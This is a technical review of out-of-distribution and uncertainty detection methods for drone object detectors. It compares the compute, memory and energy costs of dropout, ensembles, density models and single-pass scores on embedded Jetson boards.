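Monte Carlo dropout has no fixed number of passes, and researchers have chosen very different ones. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 to draw smooth graphs but considered 10 enough for a reasonable estimate. *Uncertainty-Aware Online Extrinsic Calibration* (2025), which concerns the relative positions of sensors, uses 25 and reports that uncertainty estimates improved clearly between 5 and 25. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses 50, based on earlier studies. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) uses 200 and reports that 50 or 500 would have made no significant difference.

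*Active learning with MaskAL reduces annotation effort for training Mask R-CNN* (2021) compares certainty estimates from different numbers of passes with the estimate after 100 passes, the most that the researchers' GPU could perform. The estimates differed most from the 100-pass value below 10 passes, moved gradually closer to it between 10 and 40, and changed little between 40 and 90. Because the 100-pass estimate was the reference, the experiment could not reveal any error that remained in it.

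The number of passes needed also depends on the task and the network. Ahmed and colleagues cite a network with only six layers that needed as many as 94. Qendro and colleagues tried 3 to 30 passes on recordings from motion sensors that people carried. Their measure, which falls as the predicted probabilities fit the true answers better, dropped from 30.1 with 3 passes to 5.6 with 10 and 4.1 with 30. Going from 3 to 10 passes was clearly worthwhile, but the next 20 brought a much smaller gain.

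A number of passes that is enough for a research dataset may be too few for a drone. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), a study of brain-tumour classification, tests 10 to 100 passes and treats the number as sufficient once the average uncertainty stops changing much. Random errors largely cancel in an average over many images. A drone has to judge each object separately, and a score close to the threshold can cross it by chance, so the same frame might raise a flag on one run and not on the next. If an object stays in view, the software can average scores over successive frames. Ten passes on each of three frames would reduce the random error about as much as 30 passes on one frame, but the flag would come two frames later.

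### Density models

A density model assigns each image x a probability density, p(x), and a low density suggests that the image is novel. The model's cost comes on top of the detector's:

relative cost = 1 + c·S

Here c is the compute needed to run the density model once, relative to one pass of the detector, and S is the number of runs per image. Normalising flows have a high c, diffusion models have both a high c and a high S, and autoencoders usually need the least compute of the three.

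A normalising flow passes the image through a series of reversible steps. Training adjusts these steps until familiar images come out as numbers z that follow a standard bell curve. The density of the original image is then

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det J|

where J is the matrix of derivatives of z with respect to x. Its determinant measures how much the steps stretch or squeeze the space around the image. With a single number the calculation is easy. If the flow doubles its input, x = 0.5 becomes z = 1, where the bell curve has a density of 0.242. Doubling also stretches distances by a factor of two, so the density at x is twice that, or 0.484.

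A reversible step cannot discard information, because then two different images could produce the same z and the flow could not run backwards. The output therefore has as many numbers as the image, which is 1,228,800 for a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels. An object detector does not need to be reversible, so it can discard detail as it goes. The last of the four main stages in LAF-YOLOv10 produces 102,400 numbers, a twelfth as many as the image. Some flows set some of the numbers aside early to save computation, but every number still goes through at least one stage.

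Each reversible step in a flow usually contains a small network that runs at high resolution. One layer with 64 channels in and out and a 3-by-3 filter, applied at 320 by 320 positions, takes about 7.5 billion operations. That is more than four-fifths of the operations in a complete pass of LAF-YOLOv10, and a flow may have dozens of such layers.

Shrinking the image to 64 by 64 pixels would cut the computation a hundredfold. But a car can be less than 20 pixels wide in a drone image 1,920 pixels across, according to *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head*, so it would be less than one pixel wide in the shrunken image. A flow trained on such images might detect unfamiliar fog or glare but could hardly detect an unfamiliar vehicle. A flow that models the detector's features instead of the pixels would be far smaller.

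To train a diffusion model, software adds random noise to familiar images at many strengths, often 1,000, and a network learns to remove it. One way to score a new image is to add noise, remove it step by step, and compare the result with the original. The network has learned to restore only familiar images, so it should restore a novel one less faithfully. Each noise-removal step starts from the result of the previous one, so the steps have to run in sequence.

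Another way is to estimate the likelihood from the network's errors at different noise strengths. A single strength is not enough, because weak noise hides only fine texture, while strong noise hides everything except the broad layout. A full estimate adds up the errors over all the strengths, with one run of the network for each. The runs are independent, so a computer can process them together, or it can sample only a few of them and get a noisier score. If each run takes as much computation as the detector, 50 runs plus the detector take 51 times as much as the detector alone.

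An autoencoder uses an encoder to compress an image into a short code and a decoder to rebuild the image from it. After training on familiar images, it should rebuild novel ones poorly, so the difference between the original and the rebuilt image serves as the novelty score. This difference is not a probability density, but a variant called the variational autoencoder can estimate a lower bound on the image's likelihood.

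An autoencoder needs only one run. Its decoder, however, often takes about as much computation as its encoder, because the decoder's last layers work at high resolution to produce a full-size image. Designers could avoid running a separate encoder by using the object detector's early layers instead, but they would still have to run the decoder as a second network.

The time a model takes to generate an image is a poor guide to the time it takes to score one. The difference is extreme for autoregressive models, which predict each number in an image from the numbers before it. Such a model would need more than a million runs in sequence to generate a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels, but only one run to score an existing image, because all the numbers are already there. An autoencoder takes more computation to score an image than to generate one, because scoring uses both the encoder and the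 decoder, while generating uses only the decoder. A flow takes about the same amount of computation for both.

### A worked example on the Orin Nano

The table applies the formulas to LAF-YOLOv10, which took 41.2 milliseconds per frame on the Orin Nano at a peak of 11.4 watts. All runs are assumed to happen in sequence and draw the same power. The autoencoder and the diffusion model are hypothetical networks that take as much time and power per run as the detector.

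| Method | Relative cost | Time per frame | Energy per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 1 | 41 ms | 0.47 J |
| Detector and autoencoder | 2 | 82 ms | 0.94 J |
| Dropout, r = 0.05, 30 passes | 2.45 | 101 ms | 1.2 J |
| Ensemble of five | 5 | 206 ms | 2.3 J |
| Dropout, r = 1, 30 passes | 30 | 1,236 ms | 14 J |
| Detector and diffusion model, 50 runs | 51 | 2,101 ms | 24 J |

With the five-network ensemble, the drone would analyse fewer than five frames a second instead of 24. Analysing 24 frames a second at 2.3 joules each would need about 57 watts, far above the Orin Nano's limit of 15 watts in that test or 25 in its newer mode. The computer would instead keep drawing about 11 watts and fall behind the camera.

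A larger module would not solve the problem by itself. On the AGX Orin, LAF-YOLOv10 took 15.3 milliseconds, so five passes would take 77 milliseconds and allow 13 frames a second. Cooling would also add weight. Krishnan and colleagues estimated 5.4 grams of heat sink per watt, so a 57-watt computer would need about 300 grams.

The 57-watt figure is probably too high even for this method. It uses peak power rather than the lower average, and it multiplies all 11.4 watts by five, although part of that power probably keeps the board running regardless of the network's workload. If that part were 4 watts, for example, a single computer fast enough for the job and equally efficient would need about 41 watts.

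### Reducing the cost

Batching means processing several inputs or dropout passes together. Gal and Ghahramani noted that dropout passes can run at the same time, so all of them together would take as long as one. This requires idle capacity, and the Orin Nano seems to have plenty. At 24.3 frames a second, LAF-YOLOv10 performs about 0.22 trillion operations a second on a module rated at 40 trillion. The rating is for 8-bit arithmetic and the detector ran at 16 bits, but most of the arithmetic units must still have been idle.

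Memory traffic may prevent the ensemble from using that capacity. The detector's developers attribute much of its delay to one large set of intermediate results, 160 by 160 positions, which takes up most of the memory bandwidth. Each network in an ensemble would produce its own set. Batching would reduce the overhead of starting each layer and, for dropout passes, the repeated loading of shared weights, but it would not remove the traffic from these intermediate results. Five passes would take about 41 milliseconds if they overlapped perfectly and 206 if they did not overlap at all, and the actual time within that range would have to be measured.

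The delay also depends on the chip. Ahmed and colleagues note that some experimental accelerators, which compute inside the memory, have difficulty processing batches and so must run the passes one after another. Moving one of the networks to the Orin NX's separate accelerators would reduce the delay, but that network would still use energy.

Checking only some frames gives a more predictable saving. Suppose the drone runs the full ensemble once a second. The four additional passes come out of the roughly 24 that the Orin Nano can make in that second, which leaves time to analyse about 20 frames. Power would stay near 11 watts, because the GPU was already constantly busy. But a novel object that appears just after one check would go unchecked for almost a second, and the next check itself takes 206 milliseconds. At 20 metres per second, the drone would fly about 24 metres in that time.

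Checking only the objects the detector has found can save even more time. A crop of 128 by 128 pixels has one twenty-fifth the area of the full image. If time fell in proportion, running four additional networks on one crop would take 0.16 times as long as a full pass, bringing the total to about 48 milliseconds. A drone that has already chosen a target needs to check only that one crop.

The saving disappears in crowded scenes. With 25 objects, processing the crops takes as much computation as running the four networks on the whole image. The drone photographs used to train LAF-YOLOv10 contain an average of 53 labelled objects, which would bring the total to about 9.5 passes. Small crops also tend to leave more of the GPU idle, so the running time would probably fall by less than the area does. Any object without a box would still go unchecked.

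On missions that involve finding very small objects, software can divide a large frame into overlapping tiles and run the detector on each. The LAF-YOLOv10 paper estimates that this multiplies computation by four to six for a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. Running an ensemble of five on every tile would therefore take 20 to 30 passes per frame.

These estimates assume that computing load grows smoothly, but computers can slow down abruptly. Qendro and colleagues found that a Jetson Nano with 4 gigabytes of memory relied heavily on swap space, which is much slower than ordinary memory, once an ensemble reached about five networks. Each network had only five layers, so the weights alone are unlikely to explain the memory shortage. Heat can also force a processor to slow down partway through a flight, and the flight software competes with the networks for memory bandwidth. Under those conditions,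 the slowest frame's delay cannot be predicted from the number of passes.

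## Detectors that need only one pass

Most single-pass detectors add less than one percent to the arithmetic of a forward pass. They reuse values computed at different points in the network, and each leaves out some information that could have revealed a novel object.

The storage and workload figures below assume a network with 512 features and four classes, with each number stored in 32 bits. Workloads are compared with one pass of LAF-YOLOv10, which takes about 9 billion operations. A multiplication and an addition count as two operations.

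### Scores from the output

The simplest score is the largest softmax probability, which *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) introduced as a baseline. A low value suggests a novel input. The platform stores only one extra number, the threshold, and does almost no extra computation. According to the same paper, a softmax probability on its own is a misleading measure of confidence. The score works only to the extent that familiar images tend to get higher values than novel ones.

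Softmax uses only the differences between logits, so logits of 8, 1 and 0 give the same top probability, 0.9988, as logits of 10, 3 and 2.

One remedy is to skip softmax and use the largest logit, here 8 or 10. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) recommends this for networks with many similar classes. Suppose a network has separate classes for five models of truck and gives each a logit of 9 for a blurred but familiar truck. Softmax divides the probability among them, so none gets more than 0.2 and the truck looks novel, even though the largest logit is still 9.

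The energy score combines all the logits:

E(x) = −ln Σ exp(lₖ)

Here lₖ is the logit for class k, and a higher energy suggests a novel input. The logits 8, 1 and 0 give an energy of about −8, and 10, 3 and 2 give about −10, although softmax gives both sets the same probabilities. The truck and the armoured vehicle in the opening example both received a probability of 0.97, but the truck's energy is −9.03 and the armoured vehicle's is −1.03.

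Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, explain the difference with a short identity:

ln(largest probability) = E(x) + largest logit

Training tends to lower the energy of familiar images and raise their largest logit. These two changes largely cancel in the softmax probability. In one example, a familiar photograph and an image of a house number had softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

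The energy and the largest logit usually give similar rankings. With K classes, the negative energy exceeds the largest logit by at most ln K, which is 1.39 for four classes and 6.91 for 1,000. The gap is widest when all the logits are equal. Neither score flags a novel object that produces a high logit, and ordinary training does nothing to prevent such logits.

### Scores from the features

The last layer computes the logits as l = Wᵀh + b, where h is the list of features, W is a table of weights and b holds a constant for each class. With 512 features and four classes, h can change in at least 508 independent directions without changing any logit. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work that exploited this by distorting images until they resembled nothing in the training data, while the network still classified them with high confidence. A score based on the logits cannot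 detect a change that leaves every logit the same, but a score based on the features may.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features lie from those of the nearest known class. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, assume that the features of each class form a bell-shaped cloud around an average μ_c. All the clouds share one covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together:

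D(x) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Suppose there are two features, which vary independently with standard deviations of 4 and 0.5. A vehicle that differs from the average truck by 4 in the first feature alone scores (4/4)² = 1, which is ordinary. One that differs by 2 in the second feature alone scores (2/0.5)² = 16, although it is closer to the average in straight-line distance.

The covariance matrix has 512 × 512 entries and takes up about 1 megabyte. The four class averages add 8 kilobytes. For each object, the computer multiplies its features by a matrix of the same size, which takes about half a million operations, or 0.006 percent of those in the detector's pass.

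Lee and colleagues also show how to add a class without retraining the network, by computing the new class's average and updating the covariance matrix. Scaleout's ground stations could then send a drone about a megabyte of new statistics instead of a new model. The drone would recognise the new type only if the network's existing features separated that type from the others.

A softmax network need not have bell-shaped features, even though Lee and colleagues show that bell-shaped classes with a shared covariance lead to the softmax formula. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) tested the features of a trained network and found that they were not bell-shaped. The paper also notes that inverting the covariance matrix can be numerically unstable. If a feature hardly varies in the training data, the distance formula divides by a number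 close to zero, and a small rounding error can become a large distance. An 8-bit network could make this worse.

Their alternative makes no assumption about shape. It stores the features of the training images and measures the distance to the k-th closest:

z = h / ‖h‖

r(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

The bars denote length, so the first step scales every list of features to a length of 1. The scaling helps because familiar images tend to produce lists with greater length, which can lie far apart even when they point in similar directions. Without it, FPR95 was 61 percentage points worse on the largest test. But scaling also discards the length, which carries some information about novelty.

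The main requirement is storage. Storing 512 features for each of 50,000 training images takes about 102 megabytes, a hundred times as much as the covariance matrix. Comparing one object with all the stored features takes about 51 million operations, only 0.6 percent of the number in the detector's pass. But reading the features at the Orin Nano 8GB's full memory bandwidth takes a millisecond, nearly a third of the time Scaleout's drone had to spare. The computer can read them once per frame and compare every object in the frame with them.

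Larger training sets soon become too big to store in full. A million images with 2,048 features each would need about 8 gigabytes, all the memory on that board. Sun and colleagues found that, on a set of about that size, a random 1 percent of the training images worked about as well as all of them, as long as k was reduced in proportion, from 1,000 to 10. If that also held for the smaller example, the 500 stored images would need only 1 megabyte. A random sample could leave out rare but familiar views, such as a truck seen from directly above, and the detector would then flag them as novel.

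ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features and logits. Before deployment, engineers find the directions in which familiar features vary most, which together form the principal space. For a new image, the software measures the part of the features that lies outside this space, called the residual r, and turns its length into the logit of an extra, "novel" class:

l₀ = α‖r‖

ViM(x) = exp(l₀) / (exp(l₀) + Σ exp(lₖ))

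The constant α scales the residual so that the average extra logit on training images equals the average largest logit. If the average residual is 1.5 and the average largest logit is 9, α is 6. A truck with logits of 9, 5, 4 and 3 and a residual of 1.5 then gets a score of 0.49. An armoured vehicle with the same logits but a residual of 2.5 gets 0.997, although its energy is the same as the truck's.

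A principal space of 256 dimensions leaves 256 directions outside it, which take half a megabyte to store. Wang and colleagues describe ViM's extra computation as comparable to that of the network's last layer. Their networks had 1,000 classes. With only four, ViM needs 64 times as much computation as the last layer, but this is still a tiny part of the whole pass. ViM uses the length of the residual but not its direction. It can also miss a novel object whose features stay inside the principal space and produce high logits.

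| Score | What the platform stores | Storage | Operations per object | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | Threshold | Negligible | A few | Overall level of the logits |
| Largest logit, energy | Threshold | Negligible | A few | Features that do not affect the logits |
| Mahalanobis distance | Class averages, covariance matrix | 1 MB | 0.5 million | Any shape other than a bell curve |
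| Nearest neighbours | 50,000 training vectors | 102 MB | 51 million | Length of the feature vector |
| Nearest neighbours, 1% sample | 500 training vectors | 1 MB | 0.5 million | Length, and views missing from the sample |
| ViM | Directions outside the principal space | 0.5 MB | 0.3 million | Direction of the residual |

### Adjusting the features first

Some methods change the features or the score to widen the gap between familiar and novel inputs. ReAct, by Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, limits every feature to a maximum value c and then recomputes the logits and the energy:

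h̄ᵢ = min(hᵢ, c)

The method limits the value of each feature because novel images often produce a few unusually large ones, which can raise a logit by themselves. Suppose a truck logit is the sum of four features. A real truck produces 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and a novel object produces 0, 0, 0 and 3, so both logits are 3. With a limit of 1, the truck's logit stays at 3 and the novel object's falls to 1.

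The platform stores one additional number and runs the last layer a second time, which takes about 4,000 operations. It can keep the original logits for classification, so accuracy on familiar objects need not suffer. Sun, Guo and Li compared several limits on images of random noise and chose the 90th percentile of familiar feature values. At the 65th percentile, the method missed more novel images than the plain energy score did. The method also cannot help when a novel object produces features of ordinary size.

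More recent methods use information from one step earlier. Many image classifiers produce a small map for each feature, showing where in the image it is active, and then average each map to a single number. A map of 49 positions could contain one value of 4.9 and 48 zeros, or 0.1 everywhere. Both average 0.1, but only the first has a strong response in one place.

Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, recover some of this information by taking the mean, standard deviation or maximum of each map. They limit each value to c, as ReAct does, add the values up, and multiply an existing score by the total:

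γ(x) = Σ min(sᵢ, c)

new score = γ(x) × S(x)

Here sᵢ is the chosen statistic for map i, and S is usually the negative energy, which is higher for familiar inputs. With 512 maps of 7 by 7 positions, the computer reads about 25,000 numbers but stores only c. Hassan and colleagues report smaller gains on near novelty and suggest that this is because similar objects have features that are too alike.

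In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) divide the maximum of each activation map by its mean, square the result and average over all the maps. The resulting score needs no statistics from the training data. They combine it with the energy score, using a weight they choose by testing on blurred or corrupted versions of familiar images.

Both methods need checking before anyone applies them to an object detector. The negative energy can fall below zero when all the logits are negative, as they often are in detectors that score each class separately. Catalyst multiplies this score by γ, so when the score is negative, a larger γ makes the input look more novel instead of less. Wan and colleagues' ratio relies on the maps having no negative values. YOLOv8's activation function lets small negative values through, so a map's mean can be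 close to zero and the ratio very large.

### Scores that need gradients or a second pass

Several well-known methods work with an already trained network, as the scores above do, but need more than one pass. ODIN, by Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, first divides the logits by a temperature T, often 1,000, before applying softmax. It then works out how to change each pixel to raise the largest probability p, and makes a small change of size ε in that direction:

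x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ln p(x; T))

The score is the largest probability the network outputs for the altered image x̃. The alteration tends to raise this probability more for familiar images than for novel ones.

The gradient ∇ₓ measures how the result would respond to a small change in each pixel. The computer finds it with a backward pass through the whole network, which Luan and colleagues estimate takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass on a general-purpose processor. With its two forward passes, ODIN therefore takes about four times as long as the network alone. The computer must also keep every layer's intermediate results until the backward pass has used them, whereas in ordinary operation it can overwrite them.

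Gradients are also hard to compute on embedded hardware. The usual software for running networks on Jetson boards and Coral's Edge TPU prepares only the forward pass. In an 8-bit network, rounding turns smooth changes into steps, and the exact gradient of a step is zero almost everywhere, so engineers would need an approximate gradient or a second, higher-precision copy of the network.

Using temperature scaling alone would avoid the extra passes, but the score would still not reflect the overall level of the logits. Logits of 8, 1 and 0 give the same softmax probabilities as logits of 10, 3 and 2 at every temperature.

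The original Mahalanobis method also alters the image with a gradient and runs the network again. It computes distances at several layers and combines them with weights learned from validation examples. As published, the algorithm repeats the gradient step for every layer it scores. The single-layer formula given earlier is a simplified version, so the full method's accuracy figures don't apply to it. In one test by Lee and colleagues, the simplified version caught 55 percent of novel images while accepting 95 percent of familiar ones, and the full method caught 96 percent. Combining the layers without altering the image caught 91 percent. That version needs only one pass but has to store statistics for every layer.

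GradNorm, from *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021), needs only one forward pass and doesn't alter the input image. It measures how far the softmax probabilities are from a uniform distribution, computes the gradient of that difference with respect to the network's weights, and uses the gradient's size as the score. Familiar images tend to produce larger gradients than novel ones.

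A general implementation of GradNorm runs a backward pass. If the score uses only the weights of the last layer, however, the sum of the absolute gradients has a simple formula:

G(x) = Σ|hᵢ| × Σ|pₖ − 1/K|

A platform could compute GradNorm directly from the features and probabilities in a single pass, but the score would then omit any information that gradients in earlier layers could have added.

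### Networks trained to recognise novelty

The scores described so far work with an existing network. Designers can also train a network so that one pass gives a more useful score. This training takes longer, and the designers must check that the network still performs its main task well, but it may add no computation on the drone.

Liu and colleagues train an existing classifier further, using a large collection of unrelated images as examples of novelty. This training adds a penalty when a familiar image has an energy above one limit or an unrelated image has an energy below another. The platform still uses the ordinary energy as its score. The method's success depends on whether the unrelated images prepare the network for the novel objects that appear in use. Photographs of household objects might do little to help it separate an armoured vehicle from a truck.

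Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, generate the examples instead of collecting them. During training, a second network produces artificial images near the boundaries between classes, and the classifier learns to give every class an equal probability for them. Engineers discard the second network after training. On the vehicle, the software compares each image's logits with the average logits of the predicted class. Because it uses logits instead of features, the stored statistics for four classes take less than a kilobyte.

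Evidential networks replace the softmax probabilities with an amount of evidence eₖ for each class, which cannot be negative. The probability of a class and the overall uncertainty are

pₖ = (eₖ + 1) / (Σe + K)

u = K / (Σe + K)

With four classes and 36 units of evidence for "truck" alone, the probability of "truck" is 0.925 and the uncertainty is 0.1. With no evidence for any class, each probability is 0.25 and the uncertainty is 1. Calculating these values adds almost no computation to the pass. Training is harder. The network learns to produce evidence for familiar objects, but images of those objects alone cannot teach it to produce no evidence for unfamiliar ones.

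Distance-aware networks address a different problem, which is that ordinary training allows very different images to end up with nearly the same features. Three designs are well known:

- DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) learns a centre for each class and scores an input by its distance from the nearest one. A penalty during training keeps the output sensitive to changes in the image.
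- SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) limits how much each layer can stretch its input. It replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.
- DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) limits the layers in a similar way but keeps the ordinary classifier. After training, engineers fit a bell curve to the features of each class, as for the Mahalanobis distance but with a separate covariance matrix for each.

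For 512 features and four classes, DDU's covariance matrices take about 4 megabytes. DUQ uses a separate weight matrix for each class, and these take about the same space in total if each is 512 by 512. SNGP needs about 6 megabytes with 1,024 random features, a common choice. All of these fit easily on a Jetson, though not on most microcontrollers.

The limits on stretching work best in networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If the output before this addition can change by at most 0.9 times as much as the input, the distance between two images after the addition is between 0.1 and 1.9 times what it was before the layer. After ten such layers, the guaranteed minimum is only one ten-billionth of the original distance, though the limits may preserve distances much better in practice. Every common object detector also has layers that shrink the image, and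 these can remove differences completely.

### Autoencoders without the decoder

A variational autoencoder can also work as a novelty detector without its decoder. Its encoder describes an image with a small set of latent dimensions and gives a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for each. During training, a penalty keeps these close to a standard bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The novelty score adds up the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, over the chosen dimensions:

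S(x) = Σ ½(μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²)

A dimension with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 adds nothing to the score, while one with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 adds 4.8. Training still needs the decoder, because without it nothing would make the encoder preserve information about the image. After training, the platform can run the encoder alone, which roughly halves the computation if the decoder mirrors the encoder's structure.

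This takes a single pass through the encoder, but the encoder is a second network alongside the object detector, though it can be small. An encoder with four layers of 32, 64, 128 and 256 filters, each 5 by 5, would take about 0.4 billion operations on a colour image of 120 by 160 pixels if every layer halved the width and height. That is about 4 percent of the operations in the LAF-YOLOv10 pass. At this image size the encoder, like a flow run on shrunken images, would be better suited to detecting fog or darkness than unfamiliar vehicles.

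Engineers also have to choose which dimensions to add up. *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (Feng, Ng and Easwaran, 2021) describes earlier methods that kept only the most informative ones, for example nine out of 30. When Feng and colleagues trained the same design on different driving data, a dimension that had been among the most informative could stop being so. A selection made for one region or camera might therefore fail on another.

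Feng and colleagues' own design uses all the dimensions but narrows the input to motion. It calculates how parts of the image move across seven consecutive frames, then passes the horizontal and vertical motion to separate encoders with 12 dimensions each. They built it to recognise dangerous motion around a car, such as another vehicle cutting in. Calculating the motion requires extra processing, and the method largely ignores appearance, so it would probably miss an unfamiliar vehicle that moved like a familiar one.

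### Attaching a score to an object detector

Most of these methods come from image classification, where each image has one list of features and one set of logits. An object detector produces many of both for each image. How well a score works in a detector depends on the detector's design.

Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may contain objects and then classify each one. Every region has its own features and logits, so the formulas apply with little change. YOLO detectors make predictions at a grid of locations in one stage. For a 640 by 640 pixel image, YOLOv8 uses three grids totaling 8,400 locations. The software can read the features at the location that produced each box. It needs separate statistics for each grid because the grids use different features for objects of different sizes.

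Computing the Mahalanobis distance only for the final boxes adds little computation. With 53 objects in a frame, the average in LAF-YOLOv10's training photographs, it would take about 28 million operations, or 0.3 percent of the operations in the pass. But engineers have to change the exported network to output features as well as boxes.

Output scores are less useful for spotting novel objects in YOLOv8 than in a classifier. YOLOv8 has no softmax and converts each logit separately into a confidence between 0 and 1. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend using the largest logit for outputs of this kind. But YOLOv8 already uses the largest confidence to decide which boxes to keep, and this ranks boxes in the same order as the largest logit. With a common confidence threshold of 0.25, it discards every box whose largest logit is below about −1.1. An armoured vehicle with a largest logit of −2 would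 have a confidence of 0.12. A novelty detector would need that low score to flag the vehicle, but YOLOv8 would discard the box and the operator would receive no flag.

The missed-object problem affects every score that starts from a box. A Mahalanobis distance can flag an armoured vehicle that the detector labels a truck with high confidence, but it cannot flag one that the detector treats as background. Experiments on ready-made crops avoid this problem. Nitsch and colleagues used images already cropped around single objects, so their results apply only to objects that have already been found.

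Lowering the confidence threshold would give the novelty detector more low-confidence boxes to examine, but many would contain only bushes, shadows or parts of buildings. A detector that judges whether a region contains any object separately from which class it belongs to might offer a better balance, although its judgement of what counts as an object also depends on the objects in its training data.

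Another approach scores every location in the image and needs no boxes. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) does this for a segmentation network, which assigns a class to each part of an image. Each location's score is the average distance between its features and the nearest few in a library of familiar features. The resulting map could show an unfamiliar vehicle even where a detector had drawn no box.

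The library has to be small for this to work on a drone. The output of LAF-YOLOv10's last main stage corresponds to 256 features at each of 400 locations. Comparing the features at all 400 locations with 50,000 stored vectors would take about 10 billion operations, more than the detector itself uses. With 500 stored vectors, it would take about 0.1 billion.

Scoring many locations also creates more chances for a false flag. If each of 400 locations had a 5 percent chance of a false flag, an ordinary frame would produce about 20. If the locations behave independently, limiting false flags to one ordinary frame in 20 would require each location to pass 99.987 percent of the time. A threshold that strict would miss more novel objects. Averaging the scores over the frame would reduce false flags, but a small vehicle covering one of the 400 locations would barely change the average.

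### What the network's features leave out

Apart from the separate autoencoder, every method described here depends on what the network's own layers preserve. If two images produce the same features, any score calculated from those features must be the same for both:

if h(x₁) = h(x₂), then g(h(x₁)) = g(h(x₂)) for every function g

A network that separates trucks, buses, vans and cars may need features for length, windows and cab shape, but it does not need one that separates tracks from wheels, because none of its four classes has tracks. If it discards that difference, an armoured vehicle of about the right size and shape can produce the features of an ordinary truck. A larger library or a better distance formula cannot restore the missing information. Near novelty is therefore harder for these methods, because the novel object differs from a familiar one in only a few respects and the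 network may have kept no features that capture those differences.

The location maps have the same weakness. Detector training teaches a network to treat everything without a label as background. If armoured vehicles appeared unlabelled in the training images, their features would be familiar, and the map would show nothing unusual.

Earlier layers have discarded less information, but researchers disagree about how useful they are. Lee and colleagues often got better scores from early layers than from the last one, but Hassan and colleagues found that familiar and novel images looked more alike in early layers, as did Sun, Guo and Li. The studies used different scores and networks, which could explain the disagreement. Early layers mostly respond to edges and textures, so they may help more with noise or an unfamiliar camera than with a new vehicle built from familiar shapes.

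## Timing and energy measured on embedded computers

Operation counts suggest that most single-pass detectors add almost no computation. Measurements on a small Jetson board broadly confirm this for the simplest scores, but a nearest-neighbour detector took longer to run on the board than the network it was checking. Other bench tests measure how much accuracy a detector loses when engineers shrink it for a small chip, and how much slower a network runs when other programs share the computer.

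### Thirteen detectors on a Jetson Nano

Luan and colleagues timed 13 detectors that work with an already trained network. They ran them on a Jetson Nano with 2 gigabytes of memory and on a workstation with a large graphics card. The main test used ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. The table gives average times per image on the Jetson for six of the slower detectors. The last column shows the total time when the general-purpose processor did all the work.

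| Detector | Network passes and gradients, on GPU | Score calculation | Total with GPU | Total without GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL-Matching | 5.9 ms | 0.9 ms | 6.8 ms | 53 ms |
| OpenMax | 5.5 ms | 2.0 ms | 7.5 ms | 56 ms |
| GradNorm | 5.9 ms | 2.8 ms | 8.7 ms | 52 ms |
| Nearest neighbours | 5.9 ms | 7.5 ms | 13.4 ms | 65 ms |
| ODIN | 25.1 ms | Included in the passes | 25.1 ms | 307 ms |
| Mahalanobis, full method | 44.5 ms | 1.4 ms | 45.9 ms | 473 ms |

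KL-Matching compares an input's softmax probabilities with the typical pattern for each class. OpenMax uses the input's distances from the class averages to estimate the probability that it belongs to an unknown class. The softmax, largest-logit, energy, ReAct and ViM scores were so quick to compute that Luan and colleagues did not break down their times.

The nearest-neighbour result shows that operation counts can be a misleading guide to running time. The training set has 50,000 photographs and ResNet-18 produces 512 features for each, so the search probably covered 102 megabytes of stored features, as in the earlier worked example. The network's pass needs roughly a billion operations at this image size. The search needs about 5 percent as many, yet it took 26 percent longer. Using the GPU made the network nine times as fast but the search only 1.2 times as fast. On the workstation's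 graphics card, the search took six times as long as the pass. A faster board may therefore shorten the network's time much more than the detector's.

ODIN took 4.3 times as long as a single pass on the Jetson's GPU, close to the estimate of four. If that ratio held for LAF-YOLOv10 on the Orin Nano, each frame would take about 175 milliseconds instead of 41. Without the GPU, the backward pass alone took 3.7 times as long as a forward pass.

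The full Mahalanobis method was slower still because it altered the image separately for each of three layers. Calculating the distances for all three layers took only 0.7 milliseconds each time. Without the alterations, the method would therefore need about 6.6 milliseconds in total, but it would lose the accuracy they add.

Gram, a detector that compares correlations between features at every layer with the ranges found in training, ran out of memory on the Jetson. On the workstation's graphics card, its calculations took 1.5 milliseconds, ten times as long as the network's forward pass.

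Slower detectors were not reliably more accurate. On the photographs, the full Mahalanobis method was the slowest detector on the Jetson, but its AUROC for near novelty was middling. In a second test, on handwritten digits, it had the highest AUROC for near novelty. Gram had the lowest AUROC for near-novel digits and the highest for far-novel ones. Luan and colleagues recommend the softmax, largest-logit, energy, ViM and ReAct scores as safe choices for most uses, because all five ran quickly and had fairly high AUROC.

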